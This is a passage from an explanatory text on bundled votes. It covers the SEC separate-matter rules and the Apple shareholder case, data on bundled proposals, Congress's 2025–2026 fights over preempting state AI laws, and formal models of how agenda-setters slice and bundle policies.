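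They relied on two rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 1992. The rules require a company to identify "each separate matter" on the shareholder voting form, even if the matters are related, and to provide boxes to approve, reject or abstain on each one. The SEC said the rules were meant to let shareholders tell the board what they think of each matter, and to keep shareholders from having to approve things they would have rejected separately.

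The rules were a response to abuses in the 1980s, as Cox, Ferri and colleagues (2016) explain in *Quieting the Shareholders' Voice*. Managers would bundle a small immediate dividend with a new share structure that gave them voting control. Shareholders generally approved these proposals, although the new structure made it harder for anyone to buy the company at a premium later.

### Apple's defences

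Apple argued that shareholders faced only one question, whether to amend the articles. Sullivan replied that this would exempt all but the most extreme bundles, since a company could put any number of changes into one document. Apple also pointed out that other companies had combined similar changes. Sullivan answered that no court had found those proposals lawful, so they showed only that nobody had challenged them.

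The company next said that the SEC had seen the proposal and had not objected. But under the SEC's rules, its silence does not count as approval. The agency had also told an earlier court that it needed private lawsuits because it had too few staff to enforce the requirement alone.

Apple's fourth defence was that the changes were technical. It said this even of the preferred stock change, arguing that the board would ask shareholders before using its power anyway. Sullivan observed that choosing not to use a power is different from giving it up. Apple also undermined its claim that the nominal share value was minor by arguing that delaying its approval would be a "serious financial burden".

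Finally, Apple said that all four changes favoured shareholders, so nobody was using a good part to win votes for a bad one. Sullivan held that this was for shareholders to decide. Greenlight thought the preferred stock change would hurt them, and the rules gave it the right to say so. Sullivan added that the rules apply whatever a company's motives, and that even a well-meant bundle prevents the board from learning what shareholders think of each part.

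This last answer distinguishes the separate-vote rules from severance. To remove a term from a consumer contract, a court has to find that the term is unfair. Sullivan had to decide only whether shareholders could reasonably have different opinions about the four changes, and the lawsuit itself was good evidence that they could. He did not have to decide whether the board should keep its power over preferred stock.

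Apple estimated that sending out new voting papers and holding a special vote would cost about $3m. Sullivan called this a tiny sum for a company worth about $400bn, and said Apple could avoid it by waiting for the next annual meeting. But a vote in favour would have been hard to reverse, because Apple counted unvoted shares as votes against a change to its articles. Shareholders who later wanted to restore the board's power would have had to outvote both their opponents and everyone who didn't vote.

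On 22 February 2013 Sullivan temporarily barred Apple from holding the vote because he found that the proposal probably broke the rules. The meeting could go ahead without the vote, and Apple dropped the proposal. At the next annual meeting, in February 2014, Apple held separate votes on director elections, preferred stock and the nominal share value, and shareholders approved all three.

Shareholders removed the power Greenlight wanted to keep even when they voted on it separately. The separate vote showed that this change had enough support to pass on its own, which a vote on the package could not have shown.

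### How often companies bundle

To find out how common bundling was, Cox and colleagues examined proposals that the managers of large and medium-sized American companies put to shareholders between 2003 and 2012. They chose two groups in which bundling seemed likely: changes to company rules that did not fit a single category, and proposals to have every director stand for election each year. After they dropped 171 proposals with missing information, 1,349 remained.

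They then counted bundles under four definitions. A "material" item is one that significantly affects shareholders' rights.

| What the single vote combined | Proposals | Share of the 1,349 | Average vote against |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than one item of any kind | 388 | 28.8% | 4.2% |
| More than one item, at least one of them material | 317 | 23.5% | 4.7% |
| Two or more material items | 252 | 18.7% | 4.9% |
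| More than one item, including a material one that reduces shareholders' rights | 84 | 6.2% | 13.6% |

These figures do not apply to shareholder votes in general. The database contained almost 220,000 management proposals, and about three-quarters of them were to elect individual directors, which companies have to list separately. The researchers also left out mergers and executive pay. They decided for themselves which items were material, so the table shows possible violations that no court has ruled on.

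Most of the bundles did not pair items that reduced shareholders' rights with items that increased them. Of the 613 material items, 465 increased shareholders' rights and 148 reduced them. Only 55 of those 148, or 37%, shared a vote with an item that increased rights.

Some of the bundles also had a legal reason. The most common item was a move to annual elections for all directors, which appeared 210 times. In 92 cases the company combined it with a change letting shareholders remove directors without giving a reason. Nearly half of American public companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders generally gain that right by law when a company adopts annual elections. For Delaware companies, voting for the first change and against the second would have made little sense.

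But companies didn't usually need to bundle. Cox and colleagues found many that had held separate votes on almost all the same kinds of change. They argue that separate votes cost almost nothing, since the company is sending out voting papers anyway. They don't count the time shareholders need to consider a longer list, but a shareholder who wants to judge a bundle properly has to read all of it too.

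### How advisers and shareholders treated the bundles

Large investors vote at thousands of company meetings and often pay advisers for voting recommendations. The two biggest advisers, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, generally supported a bundle if they thought its benefits outweighed its harms. Under that approach, a company can add a harmful item to any proposal if the rest is valuable enough to make up for it, as in the water utility example.

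Life Technologies, a biotechnology company, used this approach successfully in 2011. It asked shareholders for a single vote on three changes. The first introduced annual elections for all directors, which ISS favoured. The second restricted where shareholders could sue, and the third changed the company's preferred stock in a way that ISS thought could help the board resist a takeover. ISS objected to the last two but recommended the package because of the annual elections. Only 0.7% of votes were against it.

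ISS opposed 31 of the 388 bundles. All 31 were among the 84 that contained a material reduction in shareholders' rights, and ISS supported the other 53. Its reports mentioned the bundling in only about 13% of cases, so investors could not rely on ISS to point it out.

Weighing a whole package also proved difficult. Of the 329 bundles on which both ISS and Glass Lewis made recommendations, at least one adviser opposed 46, but both opposed only 17. In 2004 the bank BB&T combined two changes that strengthened shareholders' rights with two that weakened them in a single proposal. ISS recommended voting against it, and Glass Lewis recommended voting for it. Separate votes would have let both advisers support the first two changes and oppose the others.

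Shareholders seldom objected unless an adviser did. When ISS supported a bundle, an average of 2.3% of votes went against it, compared with 25.7% when ISS opposed it. Seven of the 31 bundles that ISS opposed failed. Some of the difference in votes must come from the proposals themselves, because investors who study a bad proposal may reject it without advice. But when neither adviser objected, the vote against averaged 2%, which suggests that few investors looked closely.

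Cox and colleagues want advisers to oppose every improperly bundled proposal, even one that would do more good than harm. Shareholders would go without some useful changes in the short run, since companies would have to bring them back at a later meeting. The policy would also remove the reward for bundling, because attaching a weak item to a strong one would put both at risk. The California court in *Armendariz* used similar reasoning when it refused to enforce the lawful part of the employer's agreement.

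### Did bundling get unpopular measures through?

The voting figures can't show how many of the harmful items would have failed on their own, because shareholders never voted on them separately. Lucian Bebchuk and Ehud Kamar approached this question in *Bundling and Entrenchment* (2010), a study of mergers that Cox and colleagues summarise.

Bebchuk and Kamar looked at staggered boards, in which only some of the directors, often a third, stand for election each year. An outsider must therefore win at least two annual elections to replace most of the board. Many investors dislike staggered boards because they protect managers from takeovers. But in a significant number of mergers, shareholders who voted for the deal also approved a staggered board for the combined company.

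Some of those companies might have had staggered boards anyway, so Bebchuk and Kamar compared mergers in which the combined company kept one side's existing charter with mergers in which managers wrote a new charter or amended an old one. Staggered boards were most closely associated with the second group, where managers could choose the terms. Bebchuk and Kamar concluded that controlling the agenda helps managers win approval for measures that shareholders would reject in a separate vote.

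The comparison is stronger evidence than the count of bundles, because it connects a specific unpopular measure with the managers' freedom to add it. But it is not a controlled experiment, since companies that write a new charter may differ in other ways from those that keep an old one.

### What counts as a separate matter

SEC staff published guidance on mergers in October 2015. If a merger would give the acquiring company a staggered board or materially change shareholders' rights in some other way, shareholders must now get a separate vote on that change.

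For other proposals, the staff had relaxed the requirement in January 2014, less than a year after the Apple ruling. They said they would not ordinarily object if a company combined one material change with any number of immaterial ones. They also allowed companies to combine several changes to a share-based pay plan in one vote, even if the changes were material.

Cox and colleagues say the first of these exceptions contradicts Sullivan, who thought that adding technical items to a material one would still break the rules. They overstate the conflict a little, because Sullivan had already found that Apple's proposal probably contained several material changes and didn't need his remark about technical ones to decide the case. James Morphy, a law firm partner, says in *Unbundling Rules and Say-on-Pay Decisions in Apple Shareholder Case* that the remark does not bind other courts.

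The stronger, practical objection is that the company is the first to decide which changes are immaterial enough for the exception. In 2005 MKS Instruments, a technology manufacturer, combined six changes to its bylaws and said they were mainly to reflect new state law. One would have let the directors, without asking shareholders, rewrite the rules on removing directors. ISS noticed this and recommended voting against the proposal, but an investor without an adviser would have had to read all six changes and know the state law to catch it.

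The 2014 guidance also permits a single vote on matters that are "inextricably intertwined". In the SEC's example, owners of preferred stock accept a lower dividend in exchange for keeping their shares longer before the company has to redeem them. Separate votes could approve one change and reject the other, leaving one side with the benefit and no obligation. Cox and colleagues accept this example but expect companies to apply the phrase too broadly. For example, a company in the 1980s could have said that its special dividend and its new voting structure were intertwined.

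Morphy points out another option for a company that thinks two changes belong together. It can hold separate votes and announce that neither change will take effect unless both pass. This protects a genuine exchange of one change for the other, and the board still learns how much support each part has.

A company can also bring back the pressure the SEC's rules were meant to remove by making one proposal conditional on another. Suppose 90% of shareholders want a merger but only 40% want the staggered board that comes with it. In two independent votes, the merger passes and the staggered board fails. If the company makes the merger conditional on the staggered board, the 50% who want only the merger must vote for both or lose it. For this reason, Bebchuk and Kamar consider the rules too weak to prevent bundling.

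## The 2025 US budget bill and its ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on state AI laws as one clause of a large tax and spending bill. In July the Senate voted on the clause alone and removed it by 99 votes to 1. Congress thus came close to voting on the same measure both inside a package and by itself, which shareholders almost never do.

### The clause and the House vote

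The clause in President Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill" would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing existing or new laws that regulate AI. Stanford researchers cited by The Markup counted 131 AI regulations that 43 states had enacted since 2016. In California alone, the ban threatened 20 laws and 30 proposals.

A federal law *preempts* state laws when it overrides them. Congress often replaces the state laws with a national rule, but this clause contained no national rule on AI.

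The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted yes but later said she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted no if she had. MeriTalk reports that she called the clause "a pause for 10 years in federalism" and threatened to oppose the bill if the Senate sent it back with the clause still in it.

If Greene had voted no in May and nothing else had changed, the bill would have failed by one vote. But party leaders would probably have bargained with her first, perhaps by dropping the clause.

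Greene could have found the ban by reading the bill, and that would have been enough for her to object. Judging the ban's effects was much harder, because nobody in 2025 could know what AI systems would be doing by 2035 or which harms the states would want to prevent. Even a member who read every page before voting for the bill would have been accepting a provision whose effects were hard to verify.

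### Rewriting the clause to fit a budget bill

Republicans used reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and Republicans had 53. The ban therefore had a better chance in the bill than on its own, even if every senator knew exactly what it did.

The Byrd Rule, named after Robert Byrd, the senator who complained about the 1998 spending bill, limits what senators can pass this way. It requires each provision to be mainly about the budget. An official called the parliamentarian advises on which provisions comply. If a senator objects to one that doesn't, it is removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, doubted that the AI clause would survive, saying, "That sounds to me like a policy change" (Fortune, 2025).

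Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. Congress had set aside $42bn in 2021 to help states build broadband networks. Cruz's version added $500m for AI infrastructure, which the government could withhold from any state that regulated AI models in the next ten years. The parliamentarian accepted this after the committee specified that the condition did not cover the whole $42bn, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

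States could now avoid the ban by turning down the money. Divided equally, $500m comes to $10m a state, which California could easily have given up to keep its 20 laws. The Byrd Rule made the clause much weaker but didn't remove it from the package. But the parliamentarian had to decide only whether the clause was about the budget, and Cruz could satisfy that test by attaching some money to it.

### The failed compromise

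By late June the clause had drawn attention. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, lists its opponents as legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. The Teamsters union, the civil rights group NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals also opposed it. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that technology companies including Microsoft and Meta made the clause their top priority, and that the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it.

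Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, was worried about how the pause would affect state laws that protect children and recording artists. On Sunday 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten it to five years. Their agreement would also have let states keep enforcing general laws on matters such as child safety, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's voice or likeness, as long as these did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

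The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, warned that this phrase would cause lawsuits and might not save the laws Blackburn cared about. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who supported the clause, thought the exemption made those laws more likely to survive. Both were predicting how courts would interpret wording that was only a day or two old, so the compromise had added another part that senators couldn't check before they voted.

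Blackburn pulled out on Monday night. She said the clause could still let big technology companies exploit children and artists, and that Congress shouldn't block state laws until it had passed its own protections, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. She then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell and others in proposing an amendment to delete the clause.

The Senate voted to remove the ban on state AI laws early on 1 July, during a 27-hour session of votes on amendments. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it. Later that day the Senate passed the rest of the bill by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The House approved the bill by 218 to 214 on 3 July, and Trump signed it the next day.

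### How much the 99–1 vote proves

The two votes are not enough to show that almost nobody in Congress wanted the measure, which passed the House as part of the package.

The two votes came from different chambers, and the House never voted on the clause alone. Some House members did support the clause itself, including Brett Guthrie, the chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, who promised after the defeat to keep trying. Opponents had also used the six weeks between the votes to organise. The House might have approved the clause in a separate vote in May simply because few members had yet heard the case against it.

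The margin also exaggerates the opposition. Cruz voted to remove the clause, presumably because he could no longer save it. If all 47 senators on the Democratic side wanted it gone, the amendment needed only four Republicans, and Blackburn, Susan Collins and Rand Paul already opposed the clause. Of the 52 Republicans who voted to remove it, some agreed with Blackburn and others were joining the winning side, but the vote count doesn't show how many were in each group.

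The Senate result is more impressive because senators rejected a milder clause than the one the House had passed. The Senate version let states keep their laws if they turned down the money.

The vote does show that the parts could be separated, because the tax bill became law three days later without the AI clause. An unpopular part can defeat a package that has few votes to spare, and by then the clause may have endangered the bill. In the final House vote, two more Republican defections would have produced a tie and defeated the bill, and Greene had already threatened to defect. Republican leaders therefore had a good reason to drop the clause whether or not they liked it.

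### The case for one national rule

Preemption may be a good idea even if this was a bad way to pass it. A developer usually releases the same model across the country. With 50 sets of rules, it must satisfy all of them or make different versions, and a large state with strict rules can end up deciding what people elsewhere can use. Cruz's committee wanted to stop states from "strangling AI deployment with EU-style regulation". Trump argued that a patchwork of state rules would let China catch up.

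Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, spoke of "over 1,000 AI-related laws popping up across the nation". Most were only proposals. Reason counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more pending. But a developer would have grounds to worry if even a modest share of them passed.

Paul objected that a national ban would stop states from experimenting with different rules. The California Attorney General argued that federal AI law should be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could go further. A floor would protect people everywhere, but developers would still face the patchwork of state laws they complain about.

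The supporters' arguments also make a better case for a national standard than for the 2025 clause, which would have stopped the states from acting but not required Congress to act. Chilson acknowledged after the vote that Congress still had to establish a federal framework.

### Riders on the defence bill

A *rider* is a provision attached to a bill on another subject. Legislators like to attach riders to "must-pass" bills, which Congress can't easily allow to fail. The best-known must-pass bill is the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy each year.

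In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the Republican leader in the House, began seeking support for adding preemption of state AI laws to that year's defence bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Trump endorsed the plan but was also willing to "pass a separate Bill". The Democratic senator Brian Schatz called the proposal "a poison pill". Jonathan Walter, a civil rights adviser, said nobody could argue that it had anything to do with defence.

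This time the clause did not reach a vote. Sacks led a last-minute push for it, and Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued for preemption. But members of the defence committees in both chambers resisted, according to Insurance Journal (2025). A controversial rider could have held up a bill they had spent months negotiating. The final text was more than 3,000 pages long and left preemption out, as MeriTalk reported.

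The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) describes the order Trump then issued against state AI laws. Opponents doubt that a president can do alone what Congress declined to do. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) shows that the dispute continued into late November 2026.

As of July 2026, three other AI proposals were due to go into the Senate's version of the next defence bill, according to a news report posted by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026). They would restrict China's access to AI chips or the equipment for making them. These measures do concern national security, and a House committee had already approved versions of all three, so attaching them to the defence bill did not spare them scrutiny.

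A fourth proposal would let AI companies cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. If two companies jointly delayed the release of a dangerous model, a court might treat this as an illegal agreement to limit supply. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written by people who helped develop the proposal, argues that fear of antitrust lawsuits keeps companies from working together. For example, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had not discussed how to counter distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model.

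Banks, a Republican, and the Democrat Adam Schiff submitted the exemption on 13 July 2026. It was one of 108 amendments that senators submitted to the defence bill that day (Congressional Record, 2026). The House Rules Committee (2026) had published a similar amendment in June. Companies using the exemption would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce certain serious risks, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons. They would also have to notify the government before any joint delay.

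Ten days later the same two senators introduced the exemption as a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), with an important change in wording. The bill protects the agreement to delay, whereas the amendment protected companies that exchanged information or help to coordinate a delay.

Both versions bar companies from using the exemption to fix prices or divide up a market, but only when they share information, not when they jointly delay. The separate bill also keeps companies' notices to the government secret, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a delay was meant to prevent harm or to protect profits. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop a delay that broke antitrust law, if the companies failed to prove their purpose or the delay was likely to increase the risks. A senator might well ask about these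 details when considering a short bill on this one subject, but probably not when considering a defence bill with more than a hundred amendments.

In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow version of the exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. By mid-October the full House had passed the bill, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved it (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). Whether the exemption survived therefore depended on the final text, which Congress usually settles in December.

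### Offering something in return for preemption

In 2026, supporters of preemption began offering its opponents something in exchange. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would preempt, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI and apply general laws on privacy, civil rights and consumer protection, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

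The draft would also require AI developers with more than $500m in annual revenue to publish how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1bn in property damage. Violations could cost them up to $1m a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They would also face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

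Trahan's office published a list of state laws that the draft would affect. California would lose its requirement that developers summarise their training data. The AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", a term the draft does not distinguish from preemption. State attorneys general could, however, enforce the new federal standards.

Because the terms were public from the start, critics could support one part and oppose another. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed preemption, saying that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Texas Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

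The draft also went well beyond trading preemption for audits. *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) is 269 pages long and includes workforce studies, a forecasting competition and an extension of a 2015 cybersecurity law whose renewal had stalled for other reasons. Even a negotiated trade can therefore include unrelated provisions. In July, members of both parties introduced a separate bill on audits and transparency reports, drawn from the draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

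The White House was meanwhile discussing another trade, which would combine a three-year preemption of state AI laws with the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which targets unauthorised digital copies of people. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety laws*, reports that Blackburn was leading the work on the text. This was consistent with her refusal a year earlier to block state laws until Congress passed protections like these. In September Senate negotiators had a third version, which paired preemption with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

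A negotiated trade between two measures can pass even if neither measure could pass alone. Suppose that 40 of 100 legislators want preemption and dislike audits, another 40 want audits and dislike preemption, and the last 20 oppose both. In separate votes, each measure loses by 60 to 40. If each group of 40 cares more about getting the measure it wants than about blocking the other, a combined bill passes by 80 to 20. Splitting the bill would leave those 80 legislators worse off by their own standards.

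A measure that loses a separate vote was therefore not necessarily smuggled into a package. But nobody had agreed to the 2025 budget bill's tax cuts in return for the AI clause, and the bill passed without it. Legislators can usually remove an unrelated rider without losing the support the package needs. Removing preemption from the 2026 proposals, however, would take away some members' main reason for accepting the rest.

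Preemption would bind the states as soon as it took effect, but legislators can't fully know beforehand how much an audit would be worth in return, because that depends on who carries it out and what happens when a developer fails. The three-year limit limits the harm from a mistake, because states would regain their powers unless Congress renewed the ban. However, the states have no vote in Congress, so a deal that satisfies both parties there could still be bad for the states.

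None of these exchanges had become law by early December 2026. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) judged that Congress could plausibly pass only one AI measure before the November midterms, a weak one on electricity costs. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue after the Democrats' victories but thinks a federal standard is possible.

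## Who controls the split: proposers who slice and bundle, and rules against them

Senators voted 99–1 to remove the AI clause from the 2025 budget bill, choosing for themselves how to split the package. Usually the proposer makes that choice, as part of agenda control. A proposer who can divide policies into pieces and recombine them can sometimes pass policies that voters would reject both one at a time and all together.

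### A proposer facing one reviewer

In this invented example, which is simpler than the published models that follow, the leaders of a legislature want three policies equally and need a governor to sign them. The governor values them at +2, −1 and −6, compared with 0 for doing nothing, and signs any bill worth at least 0. The leaders can also offer part of a policy, and a third of a policy is worth a third as much.

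The three policies together are worth −5 to the governor, who would veto them. The first two are worth +1, which leaves the leaders room to add a sixth of the third:

2 − 1 − (6 × 1/6) = 0

The governor signs and is no better off, because the other two policies cancel out the whole benefit of the good one. A governor who could strike out items would keep only the good policy and gain 2.

The power to strike can backfire, though, if the leaders dislike the good policy and include it only as bait. Suppose they can offer only whole policies. Without the power to strike, they offer the first two together and the governor gains 1. With it, the governor would leave them only the policy they dislike, so they offer nothing and the governor gains 0.

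The leaders gain nothing extra from a single governor by spreading the policies over several bills. The governor vetoes any bill worth less than 0, so the bills that pass can't add up to less than 0. A group of voters lacks this protection, because different members can approve different bills.

### Three bills that pass what everyone opposes

In *Slicing and Bundling*, Câmara and Eguia (2017) model a legislature in which one proposer writes all the bills and the voters accept or reject each one. Their first example has three voters, and a bill needs two votes to pass. The table gives each policy's value to each voter.

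| Policy | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | +3 | −2 | −2 |
| Gun control | −2 | +3 | −2 |
| Taxes | −2 | −2 | +3 |

Each policy loses by two votes to one if the proposer offers it alone. All three together are worth −1 to every voter, so that package loses unanimously. If the proposer bundles education with gun control, voters 1 and 2 would each gain 1, but no other policy would be left to bundle with the tax policy to help it pass.

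The proposer can pass all three policies by cutting each in half and combining the halves in pairs.

| Bill | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half education, half gun control | +0.5 | +0.5 | −2 |
| Half education, half taxes | +0.5 | −2 | +0.5 |
| Half gun control, half taxes | −2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| All three bills | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each bill passes by two votes to one. Together they enact exactly the package that all three voters would have rejected.

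This can work even when voters understand what is happening. Suppose voter 1 sees it and votes against every bill. The first two bills fail, but the other two voters still pass the third, and voter 1 ends up with −2 instead of −1. All three voters would do better if they agreed to reject every bill, but any two of them could then gain 0.5 each by breaking the agreement.

### Why one bill can be safer than several

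The voters in that example wanted different things, but in Câmara and Eguia's second example, two voters rank the policies the same way, and a bill needs only one of their votes to pass.

| Policy | Proposer | Voter 1 | Voter 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Gun control | +1 | −1 | −3 |
| Taxes | +1 | −6 | −5 |

The proposer's best plan starts with a bill containing half the education policy and all of gun control. Voter 1 gains 1 from the education half and loses 1 from gun control. In the model, indifferent voters vote yes, so the bill passes. The next bill contains the other half of education and a fifth of the tax policy. Voter 2 gains 1 from the first part and loses 1 from the second, so this bill passes too. Nobody will vote for the rest of the tax policy, so it fails. Voter 1 ends up with −0.2 and voter 2 with −2, although both wanted education and neither wanted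 anything else.

If the proposer may offer only one bill, the best choice is education, gun control and a sixth of the tax policy, the same package the governor signed. Voter 1 now gets 0 and voter 2 gets about −1.83, both slightly better than with several bills.

Câmara and Eguia prove that voters like these never lose from a one-bill limit. The voters all rank the policies in the same order, and the proposer passes policies from the top of that ranking down. Even a single bill includes some policies that the voters don't want, and each extra bill lets the proposer add policies ranked even lower.

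The proof assumes that the proposer can divide policies freely, that no policy affects the value of another, and that everyone knows everyone else's preferences. The voters must also agree on which policies are worse than doing nothing. Without that agreement, a one-bill limit can hurt some voters. In the three-voter example, a proposer limited to one bill could offer all of education, all of gun control and half of the tax policy. Voters 1 and 2 would get 0 and approve it, leaving voter 3 with −2.5 instead of −1.

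Câmara and Eguia say their result supports using omnibus bills, but it does so only if the alternative is several bills that the proposer designs. If the two voters could insist on a separate vote on each policy, education would pass, the other two policies would fail, and each voter would gain 2.

They also show that such voters would prefer a unanimity rule. In the second example, the proposer could then pass only education and two-thirds of gun control, which would give voter 1 about +1.33 and voter 2 nothing. But in a legislature whose members want different things, unanimity would let any member block a policy that all the others value.

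### A fair-looking split

Jones and colleagues show how a proposer can defeat a majority without cutting up any policy. In their example, 13 voters face 21 yes-or-no issues, and each voter cares about all of them equally. A majority supports 11 and opposes the other 10. The proposer puts the popular issues in one bundle and the unpopular ones in another, then holds a vote on each bundle.

Of the 13 voters, two support all 11 popular issues. The other eleven each support five and oppose six, so they vote no, and the popular bundle fails with 2 votes. Ten voters each support six of the 10 unpopular issues and oppose four, so they vote yes, and the unpopular bundle passes with 10 votes. The outcome on all 21 issues is the opposite of what most voters want.

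Jones and colleagues compare this to gerrymandering, in which politicians draw electoral districts so that their opponents waste votes. A proposer would need to know every voter's views to do it this precisely, and the example depends on a carefully chosen pattern of opinions. But someone who checked only whether the bundles were sensibly sorted would have found nothing wrong.

### Coming back with another proposal

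A proposer can also gain by making several proposals in turn. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* gives an example with four policies, which can be labelled A to D. The proposer prefers A, then B, then C, and likes D least. Policy D is already in force. The three voters rank the policies as follows, from best to worst:

- Voter 1: D, A, B, C
- Voter 2: B, C, D, A
- Voter 3: C, D, A, B

All three voters prefer D to A. Yet the proposer can get A if there is time for three proposals, even when the voters foresee every step.

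With one proposal left, the proposer can replace D with C, C with B, or B with A, since two of the three voters prefer the new policy each time. With three left, the proposer starts by offering C. The voters know that the remaining two proposals will take them from C to A if they accept, or from D to B if they refuse. So the first vote is a choice between A and B. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A, so they vote for C, even though voter 1 likes C least.

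The proposer would have had to settle for C with only one proposal, and for B with two. Each extra chance to propose moves the result one step closer to what the proposer wants, much as each extra bill did for Câmara and Eguia's proposer.

This depends on everyone knowing when the proposals will stop, which a budget deadline can establish. Earlier research cited in the paper found that the proposer has much less power if the legislature can reopen the question indefinitely.

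Combining a policy with local spending makes the proposer even stronger. The paper shows that if the proposer can offer voters money for their districts, three rounds are enough for the proposer to get its favourite policy under majority rule. The proposer only has to be able to offer the money and doesn't have to hand it out.

### Packages as trades

A ban on packages would also prevent logrolling, the legislators' term for trades like those proposed for preemption in 2026. Such a trade helps the group as a whole if the traders gain more than everyone else loses. In the three-voter example, voters 1 and 2 gain 1 each by combining education with gun control, but voter 3 loses 4. If each policy had been worth 5 to its supporter instead of 3, the two traders would have gained 6 in total, more than voter 3's loss.

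Gilbert argues in *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* that logrolling is not necessarily harmful and that riders are a different and worse practice. The 2025 budget bill, for example, passed without its AI clause.

Trading is harder when people don't know what others want. *Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues, 2025) studies negotiations in which both sides know how much they could gain in total but not which combination of items would achieve it. It finds that the two sides can reach the best deal if they can make offers on packages, but always risk missing some worthwhile trades if they must negotiate every item separately.

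In an example adapted from *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023), a buyer values each of three items at £50. The items would cost the seller £40, £90 and £40, but the buyer doesn't know these costs. Both know that the best possible deal would create £20 of value. The buyer offers £30 for any one item, £80 for any two or £130 for all three, which is always £20 less than the items are worth to the buyer.

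The seller would lose money on every offer except £80 for the two cheap items, which covers their cost exactly. By accepting it, the seller reveals which items are worth trading. With separate offers, the buyer would have to pay £50 for each item to be sure of every worthwhile trade, and would then gain nothing. The buyer will therefore offer less and may miss a trade.

Bochet and colleagues tested the theory with volunteers at the University of Valencia, who bargained over three items by computer. When they knew the total gain and could make offers on packages, they traded 72% of the items that would produce a small gain. When they had to bargain item by item, they traded 54%. For all worthwhile items, the difference was smaller, 79% against 72%. When the volunteers did not know the total gain, allowing packages made no significant difference.

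Legislators rarely know the total gain from a deal. Unlike the buyer and seller, a legislator also can't always block a deal that makes them worse off, because a majority can pass a package at the expense of the rest, as voters 1 and 2 did.

Chen and Eraslan (2012), in *Informational Loss in Bundled Bargaining*, studied a model closer to a legislature. A committee chair wants to change a policy and has money to distribute, but doesn't know how far a colleague's views are from the chair's own. If the chair knew, packages would always be at least as good for the chair as separate votes. When the chair doesn't know, packages have two disadvantages.

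When the policy and the money share a single vote, a colleague who rejects the policy also blocks the money. In a numerical example, the chair scores −1 if neither part passes. With a single vote, the chair avoids that risk by leaving the policy unchanged and taking the money, for a score of 0. With separate votes, the chair can secure the money and still try for a modest policy change, which raises the expected score to 0.09.

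The other is that colleagues may exaggerate their opposition. If the chair can pay for support, even a sympathetic colleague has a reason to pretend to be hostile and hold out for more, so the chair learns nothing from what the colleague says. In another of Chen and Eraslan's examples, this lowers the chair's expected score from −1.8 with separate votes to −2.2 with a package. But a chair who cared only about the policy would still prefer the package, because the colleague's vote would be worth buying at any price.

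These results are about what benefits the chair, which can help or hurt everyone else. Rules against packages therefore have to stop proposers from exploiting voters without blocking trades that leave people better off.

### Single-subject rules

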